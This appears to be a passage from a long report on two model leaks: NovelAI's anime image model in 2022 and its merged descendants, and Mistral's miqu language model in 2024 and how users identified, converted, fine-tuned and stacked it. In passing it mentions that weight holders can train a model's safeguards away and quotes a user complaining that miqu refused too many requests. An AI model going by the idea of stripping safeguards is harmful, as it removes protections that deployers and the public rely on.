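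The settings that a model needs are a better clue. NovelAI had trained its model on the output of the text encoder's penultimate layer, an option that AUTOMATIC1111's interface called "CLIP skip 2". Models that inherit NovelAI's weights generally work better with that setting. JosephusCheung strongly recommended it on the model card for ACertainThing, where one heading is a question about whether the model is based on NovelAI's. But the setting only indicates how a model was trained, and other developers could use the same method without NovelAI's weights because NovelAI had explained it publicly on 11 October. Waifu Diffusion's developers, who made an independent anime model, recommended CLIP skip 2 for a test model trained on about 140,000 Instagram pictures.

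Statistical comparison of the weights can find resemblances that remain after dilution. JosephusCheung wrote an early tool for this. The usage example in *sdsim*, a packaged version of the tool, compares a leaked NovelAI file with ACertainModel, the checkpoint JosephusCheung used to make ACertainThing.

*An attempt at classification of models (SD v.1.5)* (2023), by a hobbyist, used a modified version of the tool to compare each of 100 popular models with 18 reference models, including NovelAI's. A single average score per pair gave strange groupings, because differences in separate parts of the network can produce the same average. The author therefore compared 16 parts of the network separately, which gave 288 numbers for each model, and grouped models whose numbers rose and fell together. Many anime models fell into one big cluster. The author warned that this does not prove direct descent,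 since models can resemble each other for other reasons, such as similar training pictures.

Academic methods for tracing a model's ancestry have mostly dealt with easier cases than the OrangeMix models, which combine many ancestors in different proportions. *Neural Lineage* (Yu, 2024) presents methods for predicting which of several candidate parents a network came from and demonstrates them on 300 networks. *Model Synthesis for Zero-Shot Model Attribution* (2023) describes a method that needs only the pictures a model generates. Its test used four LoRAs for each of three common base models. Each LoRA had only one base, and its pictures resembled those from that base.

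The number of models descended from NovelAI's is therefore unknown. Some time after July 2023, Kev wrote that most popular anime models could "trace their lineage to NAI in some way". The large cluster and the published recipes make that plausible, but neither shows what percentage of popular anime models descend from NovelAI's.

### Waifu Diffusion and the lead time

At about the time of the leak, hobbyists already had an open alternative, Waifu Diffusion 1.3, which, like NovelAI's model, was fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Its developers trained it for 10 epochs (passes through the data) on 680,000 anime-style images, according to PaddleNLP's *Waifu Diffusion v1.3*, a copy of the model card. Kev gives 300,000, but the card is closer to the source. If NovelAI trained on the 5.3 million images in its bucketing sample, it used almost eight times as many.

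Users clearly preferred NovelAI's model. Kev calls it a massive improvement over other anime models of the time. The five merge recipes that questianon wrote out in full all start from NovelAI's model, and none includes Waifu Diffusion. This evidence is consistent, but it comes from people willing to use leaked files, not from a controlled comparison.

The developers of Waifu Diffusion hoped to close the gap with version 1.4. On 10 November questianon reported their plans. They would train from Stable Diffusion 1.5 on uncropped pictures, an approach much like NovelAI's bucketing, and they promised better hands and a public dataset. One developer expected the new version to be "better than everything", including NovelAI's model and Anything, so nobody would need to merge models any more.

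Version 1.4 came out around the turn of the year, but it is hard to judge whether it met that goal. Kev later compared it with 14 other models using the same prompt and settings, but recommended Counterfeit and PastelMix for beginners. The test made only one picture per model, and it probably favoured NovelAI's descendants because it used CLIP skip 2 and a prompt in NovelAI's style, beginning "masterpiece, best quality".

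The next serious candidates used SDXL, which Stability AI released in July 2023. Park, Koh and colleagues' report on their own anime model, *Illustrious* (2024), lists several earlier anime models that started from SDXL. One of these, Animagine XL 3.1, came out in early 2024 and was trained on 2.1 million images.

| Open-weight model | Time after the leak | Case for and against calling it equal |
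|---|---|---|
| Waifu Diffusion 1.3 | None | Same starting point as NovelAI's model, but much less data, and users preferred NovelAI's |
| Waifu Diffusion 1.4 | About 3 months | Its developers aimed to beat NovelAI's model, but nobody published a careful test |
| Animagine XL 3.1 | About 17 months | Larger base model, higher resolution and 2.1 million images |
| Illustrious v0.1 | About 23 months | 7.5 million images; its developers report better results than widely used models |

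The lead time was plausibly 3 to 17 months, depending mainly on whether Waifu Diffusion 1.4 counts as equal to NovelAI's model. The upper half of that range seems more likely, since Kev still found NovelAI's descendants dominant after SDXL had appeared. But the descendants could have stayed popular after losing their lead in quality, because by then users had collections of merges, LoRAs and prompts that worked with them and would have lost much of that by switching.

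The comparison is difficult for other reasons too. In 2023, users mostly compared new models with Anything V3 or AbyssOrangeMix3, which were better than the leaked model itself, so the leaked model's lead looks longer than it was. Because of merging, many good anime models from 2023 may contain some of NovelAI's weights. SDXL models also need more graphics memory, so people with older computers had a reason to keep using the leaked model and its derivatives.

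The leak came within days of the service's launch, so the lead time covers almost the entire gap between closed and open anime models at the time. Even the low estimate of three months is long for a model built on a freely downloadable one.

### NovelAI's third model and the open models that followed

NovelAI's second image model, which it kept private, had the same architecture as the leaked one and a slightly higher resolution, and the company launched a third, V3, on 15 November 2023, according to *NovelAI Diffusion V3*, a community member's Q&A. V3 was based on SDXL and generated images of about one megapixel. It could imitate many artists by name, whereas data from the leak indicated that NovelAI had removed artists' names when it trained the first model.

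Ossa and colleagues trained V3 on about 6 million images, using 256 Nvidia H100 chips for roughly 75,000 chip-hours, or about 12 days if all the chips ran at once. This was more computing than Stability AI had used to train SDXL. By their 2024 report, V3 was producing 4.8 million pictures a day.

Thirteen months after the breach, paying customers therefore had something much better than the leaked model. The community member who wrote the questions and answers doubted that models people could run at home would ever catch up without "a lot of $$$" and skilled researchers willing to give their work away. The writer thought the only other hope was another leak.

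That forecast soon looked too pessimistic. In September 2024 Park and colleagues, at Onoma AI Research, described Illustrious, whose weights anyone could download. They trained version 0.1 for 781,250 steps of 192 images each, or 150 million image views, compared with 8.7 million for Animagine XL 3.1 by the same calculation. The scale of training alone separates Illustrious from earlier volunteer projects. Park and colleagues also report that it had the best results in animation style among the models they compared, though they are not neutral judges of their own model.

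Other open-weight models followed the same route. Laxhar Lab built NoobAI on Illustrious, under the same licence, and trained it on pictures from Danbooru and another tagged image site, e621. Pony Diffusion V6 XL also uses SDXL. Its line goes back to at least November 2022, when questianon listed a second pony and furry model by AstraliteHeart. *Model Synthesis for Zero-Shot Model Attribution* names Pony, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the three most used base models on Civitai, a large site for sharing image models. In 2026 some users moved to Anima, which is not a Stable Diffusion model. The model card for *OOO ANIMA 29B V10*, a fine-tune of one Anima version, traces that version to Nvidia's Cosmos-Predict2.

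### What survives in the newer models

Hardly any of NovelAI's leaked weights can have survived this change, because merging requires models of the same shape. SDXL has a different shape, with about 2.5 billion weights against roughly 1 billion in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and Anima differs even more. Some of the NovelAI model's style could still have been passed on indirectly. Park and colleagues added computer-generated pictures to the training data for later versions of Illustrious and did not name the model that made them. A model trained on pictures from a NovelAI descendant would pick up some of its style without containing any of its weights.

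Prompt habits have lasted longer. Zhang and colleagues cite a prompt beginning with "masterpiece" as an example of how people used NovelAI's service in 2022. Park and colleagues later attached "masterpiece" and "best quality" to the highest-scoring pictures in their training data, so the words affect what Illustrious draws. NoobAI's developers did the same, reserving "masterpiece" for the top 5% by popularity, according to Laxhar Lab's *NoobAI XL V-Pred 1.0*. NovelAI itself had removed the word from V3 because it clashed with other concepts. Danbooru's descriptive tags also survive, but they come from the image board, and other developers would probably have used them without NovelAI.

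Some training methods also carried over, mostly through NovelAI's publications. Park and colleagues initially put each picture's tags in an order taken from NovelAI's public documentation. NoobAI uses two techniques that Ossa and colleagues had described for V3, both taken from published research. The first is to include pure noise in training. Stable Diffusion and SDXL were trained on noisy pictures that always kept some trace of the original's average brightness. But they start from pure noise when generating a new picture, and they tend to produce medium brightness even if the user asks for complete blackness. Training on pure noise requires the second technique, because a model trained only to predict the noise learns nothing when the input is all noise. V3 instead predicts a quantity called *v*, which shifts towards the finished picture as the noise increases.

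The leaked code had less influence on how later developers prepared their data. According to *NovelAI Diffusion V3*, it showed that NovelAI had left out comics and artists' names, and had put each picture's tags in random order. Park and colleagues instead kept most comics, labelled pictures with artists' names and at first used a fixed tag order.

Merging remains common, now with openly released models. *SweetTooth V1 (merge)* combines two merges made from a total of four models in the Illustrious family. Its maker published the parent models and their proportions, which work out to 42%, 28%, 18% and 12% for the main network.

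### Effects on artists and people in pictures

Zhang and colleagues used the leak to measure how AI affected the market for commissioned art. They collected 197,068 orders from a leading Chinese commission site, dated January 2022 to February 2023, and compared anime character portraits, which the leaked model could draw, with wallpaper, which it could not. Prices and orders in the two markets had moved in parallel before October 2022. They estimate that after the leak, the average price of a portrait fell by 64% relative to wallpaper, orders rose by 121% and total revenue rose by 56%.

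Those three figures cannot all be ordinary percentages, because a 64% lower price and 121% more orders would reduce revenue by about 20%. They are consistent as logarithmic estimates, because −0.64 + 1.21 = 0.57. If they are logarithmic, the price fell by about 47%, orders more than tripled and revenue rose by about 75%. These changes are in the same directions as the reported figures.

Most of the growth came from cheap orders by private customers, while commercial orders stayed fairly stable. Artists who had registered before the leak received 97% of the orders after it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing artists gained, but total revenue does not show how many hours they worked for it or how unevenly they shared it. The study period also includes Anything V3 and several months of other new models, so the estimate covers the arrival of anime generators in China in general, starting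 with the leak.

Sexual images of real people are a more serious harm, but there is little evidence about the role of models derived from NovelAI's. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied a 4chan board where users ask others to make such images without the consent of the person shown. Over 41 days in early 2026, they identified 24,105 images and videos, 56% of which showed people who were not celebrities.

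Cui and colleagues used commercial detection software to estimate which model had made each fully generated image. The software attributed 42.4% of these images to Stable Diffusion and SDXL combined, and 15.3% to Flux, a newer open-weight model. They also collected 4,216 fine-tuned models that users had shared on the board, of which 35.9% were based on SDXL and 29.5% on Flux. They do not single out any descendant of NovelAI's model.

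The totals could still include images from a descendant of NovelAI's model, because the researchers grouped images by broad model family and would have counted it under Stable Diffusion rather than SDXL. SDXL accounted for 36.4% of the celebrity images and 18.2% of the others, which leaves between 6% and 24% of all fully generated images for the older Stable Diffusion models, and probably about 16%. NovelAI's descendants can account for no more than that, and most likely for much less, since they specialise in drawings and these images imitate photographs. The calculation excludes partly altered real photographs, because the software could not reliably identify the model used.

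An earlier study, *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), limited its analysis of models that imitate real people to those with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in their names, so a model called Anything or AbyssOrangeMix would not normally have qualified. Both studies concern real people, so neither covers explicit drawings of fictional characters, which several of the merges described above were better suited to produce.

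## Miqu, January 2024: how a leaked Mistral model was found and identified

Almost sixteen months after the NovelAI breach, a language model called miqu-1-70b appeared on Hugging Face with no developer named. It came from Mistral, but nobody had broken into the company to get it. Users spent several days working out where the model came from before Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed its origin on 31 January 2024.

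Mistral's own release habits made the file harder to identify. The company had released its first model, Mistral 7B, as a BitTorrent download (Clark, *Import AI 342*, 2 October 2023). On 8 December 2023 it tweeted an unexplained link to another torrent (Willison, *Mixtral of experts*). The 87 GB download contained Mixtral 8x7B, a "mixture of experts" network, which uses only some of its parts for each token. Mistral published a description three days later. It also began selling access to a stronger model, Mistral Medium, which it considered competitive with GPT-4 but whose weights it did not release. When a capable and apparently Mistral-like model turned up without explanation, it could therefore have been a leak of Medium, a publicity stunt or a fake.

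### From the upload to the confirmation

The date of the upload is uncertain. VentureBeat puts it "on or about January 28". Second State (2024), a software company that published a guide to running the model, wrote that the upload was six days old. It wrote this on the day of Mensch's statement or the next day, which points to an upload on 25 or 26 January. Hobbyists were certainly discussing the model on the weekend of 27 and 28 January, and by then someone had posted a dequantized copy.

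The uploader used the name "miqudev" and wrote little on the page beyond the prompt format. An anonymous user, possibly the same person, posted a link on 4chan on the day of the upload. The upload contained several quantized versions of a model with about 69 billion weights. The weights would take up 138 GB at 16 bits each but need only about 35 GB at 4 bits, plus a little extra for the format, so people could run the 4-bit version on a high-end Mac or a computer with two gaming graphics cards.

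Over that weekend, members of a Discord community for people who run language models at home argued about where the model came from. Some thought it was a leaked Mistral Medium and others thought it was a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2, according to AI News' *RWKV "Eagle" v5* (2024), an automated digest of such discussions. The digest also mentioned possible distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, and concluded that nobody had proved anything. Other people suspected that Mistral itself had leaked the model to attract attention.

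On 31 January a tester known as anton posted benchmark results for the "mystery" model and asked whether it was a real leak. Mensch addressed the question on X the same day. He also commented on the Hugging Face page, suggesting that the uploader "might consider attribution".

In a thread on the same page titled *Ethical issue(s)*, a user then asked for the model to be removed out of respect for Mistral's contributions to open-source AI. Most replies were hostile or joking, and several people said they would share the files elsewhere.

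### What Mensch said

Mensch's statement was short but contained several separate claims:

- An "over-enthusiastic employee" of one of Mistral's early-access customers had leaked the model.
- The leaked copy was quantized and watermarked.
- It was an old model that Mistral had trained and "distributed quite openly".
- Mistral had retrained it from Llama 2 as soon as it had access to its whole computing cluster, so that it could start working quickly with a few selected customers.
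- Its pretraining had finished on the day Mistral released Mistral 7B.
- Mistral had made good progress since then.

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a very large amount of general text. Mensch's wording suggests that Mistral took Llama 2's weights and continued this stage with its own data, which is a much bigger job than an ordinary fine-tune. He did not say how much data or computing power Mistral used. Since Mistral 7B came out in late September 2023, the model was about four months old when it leaked.

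The statement does not name the customer, the employee, Mistral Medium or miqu, but Mensch's comment on the upload's page leaves little doubt that it refers to miqu.

There are good reasons to believe the main points of Mistral's account. Mistral had nothing obvious to gain by claiming a stranger's model, and the watermark presumably helped it recognise its own. It was also slightly awkward for a company known for training its own models to admit that an important early product had started from a competitor's weights. The description of the model as "old" is less certain, because Mistral had reason to play down the loss and outsiders could not check the date.

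### How good the earlier clues were

Before the confirmation, users had to rely on the files and the model's behavior to identify it. The best clues were those a prankster could not easily have faked.

The name was the weakest evidence of the model's origin. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase, asked on LinkedIn whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". The guess fits Mensch's later description, but anyone could have chosen such a name to make people think of Mistral.

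The prompt format was only slightly better evidence. Chat models are trained with special markers around a user's request, and miqudev's page listed the format that Mistral's models use. But anyone fine-tuning a model can choose that format, and Llama 2's chat models use very similar markers.

Users also examined the architecture. One person studied statistics of the weights and announced that the model had Mixtral's design, with 80 layers and eight experts, although the file was labelled as a Llama model. The same person later called this a false alarm and suggested that someone had assembled the model by duplicating some layers and widening others. Llama 2 70B also has 80 layers and about 69 billion weights, so neither theory was needed to explain the architecture. The match was good evidence of a connection with Llama 2, but it did not show who had trained the model further.

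The context length, the amount of text a model can process at once, was more informative. Llama 2 was built for 4,096 tokens, but PromptLayer's catalogue entry *miqu-1-70b* gives 32,000 for miqu and warns users not to change its position settings. The model card for *miqu-1-120b*, a later merge, gives 32,764 and notes that this "weird number" came from the original.

The position settings control how the model keeps track of word order. Llama models use rotary position embedding, which turns pairs of numbers through an angle that depends on a token's position:

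*angle = p × b^(−2i/d)*

Here *p* is the position, *i* identifies the pair, *d* is the number of values in each attention head, and *b* is a base chosen by the developer. If *d* = 128 and *i* = 32, then with a base of 10,000 the pair turns by 0.01 radians per token and completes a full circle after about 628 tokens. With a base of 1,000,000, it turns ten times more slowly and takes about 6,283 tokens. Slower turning helps the model distinguish positions that are far apart, but the model usually needs further training to use the new angles well.

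Miqu and Mistral's 7B Instruct v0.2 both had a raised RoPE base, and Mixtral was also designed for a context of 32,000 tokens. This resemblance pointed towards Mistral and made a simple merge of ordinary Llama 2 models less likely. But raising the base was a publicly known method, and another well-funded developer could have used it.

The most direct way to compare miqu with Mistral Medium was to send both models the same questions, which anyone with access to the paid service could do. Some users found the answers similar, though miqu seemed weaker on difficult tasks. A model distilled from Medium would also sound like it, so similar style alone could not prove a leak. Long passages that matched word for word would have been much stronger evidence, especially if both models had been set to choose the most likely token every time.

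Miqu's benchmark scores ruled out a crude fake but did not identify the developer, because hobbyists were already making strong models by fine-tuning and merging Llama 2. By 30 January, the clues together made Mistral the most likely source, but until Mensch's statement it remained possible that Miqu had been distilled from a Mistral model.

### A later test of the weights

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) later checked Mensch's claim about Llama 2 in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. They used a statistical test for whether two models started training from separate sets of random numbers. If the models did not, one descends from the other or both share an ancestor.

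It works because the order of the units inside a network's layers is arbitrary. Shuffling the units and moving their connections with them would not change the model's answers. So if two developers start from different random numbers, any similar units in their models will end up in unrelated positions. Fine-tuning changes the units a little but leaves them where they were.

For a given layer, the researchers compare every unit in one model with every unit in the other and find the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total similarity. They then calculate how closely this pairing follows the original order:

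*r = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (h(h² − 1))*

where *h* is the number of units and *dᵢ* is the difference between the positions of unit *i* and its partner. Suppose that a layer has five units. If units 1 to 5 of the first model pair with units 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4 of the second, the squared differences add up to 2 and *r* is 0.9. If they pair with units 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2, the sum is 26 and *r* is −0.3. Five units are too few to prove much, but real layers have thousands, so even a moderate *r* would be extremely unlikely for unrelated models.

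Zhu and colleagues ran their tests on 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself, so the tests can detect the connection even after heavy retraining. They also confirmed that miqu derives from Llama 2 70B.

This settles miqu's ancestry but does not prove that Mistral did the retraining. In *Performance*, a Hugging Face discussion from after Mensch's statement, one participant still thought miqu might be a merge of recent 70-billion-weight models, fine-tuned and passed off as a leak. Many such models came from Llama 2, and a merge of them would pass the same test. The evidence against the merge theory is Mensch's confirmation.

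### How well the model performed

Volunteers posted most of the available scores, with few details. The EQ-Bench and MMLU figures below are from AI News' *miqu-1-70b*, and the other two results are from anton's post, which Second State reproduced.

| Test | Task | Miqu's result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQ-Bench | Judge how strongly characters in a dialogue feel various emotions | 83.5 and 84.5 in two reports | Quantization and settings not stated |
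| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 74 | Quantization and settings not stated |
| HumanEval | Write short Python programs that pass automatic checks | About 61% | One tester, settings not stated |
| MT-Bench | Answer two-part questions, with GPT-4 as the grader | Just behind Mistral Medium | Same tester, exact score not stated |

AI News adds that Mistral's chief executive confirmed the results, but Mensch's statement contains no scores.

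The missing quantization level matters because users who tried versions at about 2, 4 and 5 bits per weight got mixed results and agreed that more bits gave better answers. Some of the disagreement about miqu's quality may therefore have come from people running different files. The one-point difference between the two EQ-Bench scores could have the same cause or be ordinary variation between runs.

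Mixtral, which anyone could download legally, is the most useful comparison. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, miqu equalled or beat it "in most tests" during early community testing. Second State asked the 2-bit version of miqu how many apples a person has today after eating three last week. Miqu answered correctly and Mistral 7B did not, but Mixtral had also answered correctly when the company tried the question earlier, so the riddle did not distinguish miqu from Mixtral. A single riddle is also weak evidence of general ability.

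Miqu also had a competitor in programming, Code Llama 70B, which Meta released on 29 January, two days before Mensch's statement. It scored 67.8% on HumanEval, according to The Decoder's *Code Llama 2*, about seven points more than anton measured for miqu. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the gap was about 11 problems and could be partly luck, but it gives no reason to think that miqu was better at programming.

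Users' opinions varied as much as the scores. Some praised miqu for following instructions well and noticing its own mistakes mid-answer. A commenter quoted on Slashdot's *Mistral Confirms New Open Source AI Model Nearing GPT-4 Performance* called it a "middle of the road 70b model" that refused too many requests. Labonne thought it was among the best open models, possibly the best.

### Compared with GPT-4

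Much of the excitement came from the idea that a model people could run at home was nearly as good as GPT-4. That comparison rested mainly on EQ-Bench, which tests how well a model judges emotions in a dialogue, and where miqu came close to GPT-4. The Decoder reported that miqu beat every language model except GPT-4 in one benchmark, possibly the same one. A model can score high on EQ-Bench and still be much weaker at reasoning or programming.

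The wider evidence puts miqu below the frontier. VentureBeat said GPT-4 was still the strongest language model by most benchmarks, ten months after its launch. On HumanEval, GPT-4 scored just below Code Llama's 67.8%, which was still several points ahead of miqu. On 10 January, the group behind Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, reported that Mistral Medium performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude. If miqu was slightly weaker than Medium, as anton's MT-Bench result suggests, it was in the group behind GPT-4.

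Among models that people could download, however, miqu was one of the strongest.

### Was it Mistral Medium?

Some reports treated Mensch's statement as an answer to this question. AI News wrote in a headline that miqu was "confirmed to be an early Mistral-medium checkpoint", and Second State called its copy "the leaked 'Mistral Medium'", but Mensch had not confirmed either description.

Miqu could have been the model Mistral was selling as Medium, an earlier version of it, or a separate model trained on similar data. The similar answers and close MT-Bench scores suggest some connection. The dates also fit, since miqu's pretraining finished in late September and Medium became available in December, which left time for more work on the same model.

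Mensch referred to an "old model" and to progress since then, which makes it less likely that miqu and Medium were identical. The impression that miqu was worse at difficult tasks also makes this less likely, although quantization could explain a small difference. The test results are mixed, since miqu beat Medium in some of the comparisons that The Decoder mentions.

An early version of Medium is the most natural explanation, but the evidence is too limited to rule out a separate model. Comparing the weights would probably settle the question, but Zhu and colleagues' method requires both models' files, and customers of the paid service could see only Medium's answers.

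### A leak through a customer

An intruder stole NovelAI's model, whereas Mistral had given miqu to customers, and an employee of one of them leaked it. Better protection of Mistral's own computers would not have prevented the leak, because the leaked copy was already outside them.

Mistral had a commercial reason to accept that risk. Some businesses prefer to run models on their own machines because they have data they do not want to send to an outside service. A developer can serve them without publishing the weights, but it then depends on each customer's security and on the honesty of everyone there who can copy the files. Small risks add up quickly as a developer takes on more customers. If, for illustration, 20 people had access and each had an independent 1% chance of leaking the model in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

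Meta's LLaMA had also leaked after the company shared it with approved researchers. Mistral probably shared its model with far fewer recipients, since Mensch spoke of "a few selected customers", but one person still leaked it.

A developer in this position can limit the damage from a leak by giving customers an older model, keeping the full-precision weights to itself, and marking each copy so that it can trace the source. Mistral's leaked copy was old, quantized and watermarked, although Mensch did not say whether the customer received it quantized or someone quantized it later.

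Because the model leaked through a customer, outsiders also learned less about how it was made. NovelAI's intruder took training code along with the weights, whereas miqudev posted only the files for running the model, without Mistral's training data or code. The most useful detail about the method, that Mistral had started from Llama 2, came from Mensch.

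## What users built from miqu, and how soon open models matched it

The files miqudev posted were enough to run the model but awkward to build on. They held quantized weights in a format meant for running models at home, whereas the common programs for fine-tuning and merging expected 16 bits per weight. Nobody outside Mistral, except perhaps a few of its customers, had a 16-bit version, so someone had to convert the leaked weights to that format before users could change the model much.

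### What quantization loses

Programs usually quantize a model in small blocks of, say, 32 weights. For each block they store one scale, *s*, and for each weight *w* they store a whole number, *q*. To run the model, they multiply the two and get an approximate weight, *w′*:

*q = round(w / s)*

*w′ = s × q*

A simple 5-bit scheme uses the whole numbers from −15 to 15 and sets the scale so that the largest weight in the block, by absolute value, becomes 15 or −15. A 3-bit scheme uses only the whole numbers from −3 to 3. The table shows both schemes applied to a block of four invented weights. The largest by absolute value is −0.48, so the scale is 0.48 / 15 = 0.032 at 5 bits and 0.48 / 3 = 0.16 at 3 bits.

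| Original weight | *q* at 5 bits | Recovered weight | Error | *q* at 3 bits | Recovered weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 10 | 0.320 | 0.010 | 2 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| −0.12 | −4 | −0.128 | −0.008 | −1 | −0.16 | −0.04 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.064 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| −0.48 | −15 | −0.480 | 0 | −3 | −0.48 | 0 |

The error is at most half the scale, which is 0.016 at 5 bits and 0.08 at 3 bits. At 3 bits the third weight rounds to zero. One unusually large weight raises the scale and makes the rest of its block less accurate, which is why the blocks are small. Miqudev's 5-bit file uses a more elaborate format but loses precision in the same way.

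Dequantization calculates *s × q* for every weight and stores the result in 16 bits. In the 5-bit example, quantization turns every weight between 0.048 and 0.080 into a 2, so dequantization returns 0.064 for all of them. A 16-bit number could store 0.05 much more precisely, but the quantized file no longer contains the original weight.

People accept the loss because the files are much smaller. Miqu takes up 43 GB at 5 bits per weight instead of 138 GB at 16 bits, or about 47 GB if each block of 32 weights also needs a 16-bit scale. *miqu-1-70b-sf-GGUF*, a set of files that mradermacher later made from a converted copy, includes one of 37.5 GB, at a little over 4 bits per weight, and one of 31.3 GB. Converting the 5-bit file back to 16 bits roughly triples its size without making the model any better.

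### The conversion that others built on

Most of the well-known derivatives start from one conversion, by a user called 152334H. A hosting service's listing, *miqu-1-70b-sf* (2024), dates it to 30 January, the day before Mensch's statement. Another user, alpindale, had already posted a conversion. Converting the model also involves rearranging the tables of weights into the layout that training programs expect, and 152334H, in *miqu-1-70b-sf*, described the new version as arranged "less wrongly" than alpindale's.

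As a check, 152334H gave the converted model and the 5-bit original the same request for a piece of comic prose. The two answers were identical for 22 words, then diverged. The difference is probably harmless, because the two programs round their intermediate results differently, and once one word differs, everything after it can too. 152334H also measured 74.0% on the multiple-choice test MMLU, consistent with the 74 that circulated for miqu. Neither check shows how much the model lost when someone first quantized it, because outsiders had no 16-bit original to compare it with.

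The loss of precision may have made fine-tuning harder. In *Results of testing*, a Hugging Face discussion of a later merge, one developer complained that weights recovered from a 5-bit file were very hard to fine-tune precisely, and that some analysis tools returned infinite values for parts of the model. But QLoRA, a popular way of training LoRAs on large models, quantizes the original weights to 4 bits during training to save memory, and it usually works well. The wrong file format was probably a bigger obstacle than the missing precision, and 152334H had removed the format obstacle within days of the leak.

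In April 2025 Hugging Face listed 102 derivatives of 152334H's conversion: 25 fine-tunes, 50 merges, 13 adapters (add-on files such as LoRAs) and 14 quantizations. Quantizations were thus about one in seven of the total, compared with 13 in 18 of the IBM model's direct children in the study by Laufer and colleagues. The comparison slightly favors miqu, since miqudev had already supplied quantized files and there was less need to make more. The categories are also loose. Hugging Face counts *miqu-1-120b* as a fine-tune, although its maker did no training.

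The 50 merges exist despite a licence that forbids them. Soon after posting the conversion, 152334H added terms called NOMERGE, which permit nearly every use except combining the weights with those of other models. According to a participant in *Performance*, 152334H conceded that the change could not apply to copies people already had. Another participant pointed out that anyone who came later could dequantize miqudev's files themselves.

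### Senku and the other fine-tunes

Fine-tunes appeared almost immediately. The hobbyists Undi and IkariDev made one as a quick experiment. A host's listing, *MiquMaid-v1-70B* (2024), dates it to 31 January, the day Mensch confirmed the leak. The best known, Senku-70B, followed on 6 February, according to Backyard AI's *Senku Full 70B*.

Shinoji Research published the full settings for *Senku-70B-Full*, which it made by training a QLoRA of rank 32 for one pass through SlimOrca, a public collection of instructions and answers. For a model of this shape, an add-on of that rank has about 414 million parameters, or 0.6% as many as the model itself. The training log implies about 3,500 steps of eight sequences each, with up to 8,192 tokens in a sequence, so Senku was trained on at most 230 million tokens. Meta had trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion. Someone had reduced the underlying miqu weights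 to 5 bits, 152334H had expanded them to 16, and the training program reduced them again to 4.

On EQ-Bench, Senku scored 84.89 with Mistral's prompt format and 85.09 with ChatML. Shinoji Research called Senku the first open-weight model to overtake GPT-4 on this test, although a fine-tune of leaked weights is not open-weight in the sense used here. AI News had reported scores of 83.5 and 84.5 for miqu itself. The fine-tuning therefore gained between 0.4 and 1.6 points, depending on which scores one compares, and miqu's own two scores differ by a full point.

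It is also unclear what such a small gain would mean. Paech (2023), who designed EQ-Bench, tested a first version with 60 questions and found that scores were highly repeatable and had a 0.97 correlation with MMLU scores across many models. Senku's scores come from the second version, which has 171 questions and a new scoring system. If these results also hold for the second version, they are a good reason to trust a 20-point difference between two models, but little reason to trust a one-point difference between a model and its own fine-tune. On MMLU itself, Senku scored slightly lower than miqu.

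The other results are mixed. Hugging Face ran both models through the six tests of its Open LLM Leaderboard.

| Test | Task | Miqu, converted | Senku |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Science questions | 73.04 | 71.50 |
| HellaSwag | Choose the likeliest continuation of a passage | 88.61 | 87.88 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 75.49 | 75.20 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 69.38 | 61.96 |
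| Winogrande | Work out what a pronoun or blank refers to | 85.32 | 84.77 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 67.70 | 71.34 |
| Average | | 76.59 | 75.44 |

Senku scored more than seven points lower than miqu on TruthfulQA and almost four points higher in mathematics. Without TruthfulQA, their averages are nearly the same, at 78.0 for miqu and 78.1 for Senku. Even the gain in mathematics is uncertain, because in tests that Shinoji Research cites, switching Senku from Mistral's prompt format to ChatML lowered its GSM8K score from 77.18 to 71.04.

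People who tried the fine-tunes for writing were not much more impressed. In *Your benchs on 2 more models?*, a tester with a private benchmark reported that neither Senku nor Miqu-70B-Alpaca-DPO, another fine-tune, was significantly better overall than the original. The tester also found Senku drier and more formal than the original. The person who requested the tests agreed about the dryness but planned to keep all three models.

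Fine-tuning also did not reliably remove miqu's safeguards, although anyone with the weights can in principle train such safeguards away. A participant in *Results of testing* tried more than a dozen miqu fine-tunes, and each still refused at least one of the test questions.

### Making a bigger model by repeating layers

The most unusual derivatives were larger than miqu. Their makers copied some of its 80 layers and added the copies to the original stack to make a deeper network, without any further training.

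This works at all because of how the layers fit together. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, *x*, and every layer *f* adds something to that list:

*x → x + f(x)*

The list stays the same length through every layer, so software can run the layers in any order without an error. The answers may no longer make sense, though, because in training each layer only received lists from the layer just below it.

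Others copied the recipe of Goliath-120b, which alpindale had released in November 2023, before the leak. *LLM Neuroanatomy* (Ng, 2026) describes Goliath as alternating slices of about 16 layers from two fine-tunes of Llama 2 70B. The slices overlap, so the output of the first model's layer 16 goes into the second model's layer 9. Ng did not consider Goliath a breakthrough in quality but was astonished that it worked.

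A hobbyist called wolfram applied the idea to miqu alone. *miqu-1-120b* consists of seven slices of 20 layers each: layers 1 to 20, 11 to 30, 21 to 40, and so on up to 61 to 80. Layers 11 to 70 therefore occur twice and the first and last ten once, which makes 140 layers. Each layer has about 0.86 billion weights, and the tables that turn words into numbers and back add half a billion, which brings the total to 120 billion. According to wolfram's *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, a smaller version uses three slices of 40 layers, for 120 in total.

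Miquliz is closer to Goliath. It combines miqu's layers with those of lzlv, a Llama 2 derivative, and Hugging Face's *miquliz 120b GGUF* credits Goliath's recipe.

A model with 140 layers needs 1.75 times as much computation per token and 1.75 times as much memory as one with 80, so it runs considerably slower. One user quoted on the page for *miqu-1-120b* found it very slow but liked it so much that they were close to cancelling their ChatGPT subscription.

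### Whether the bigger models were better

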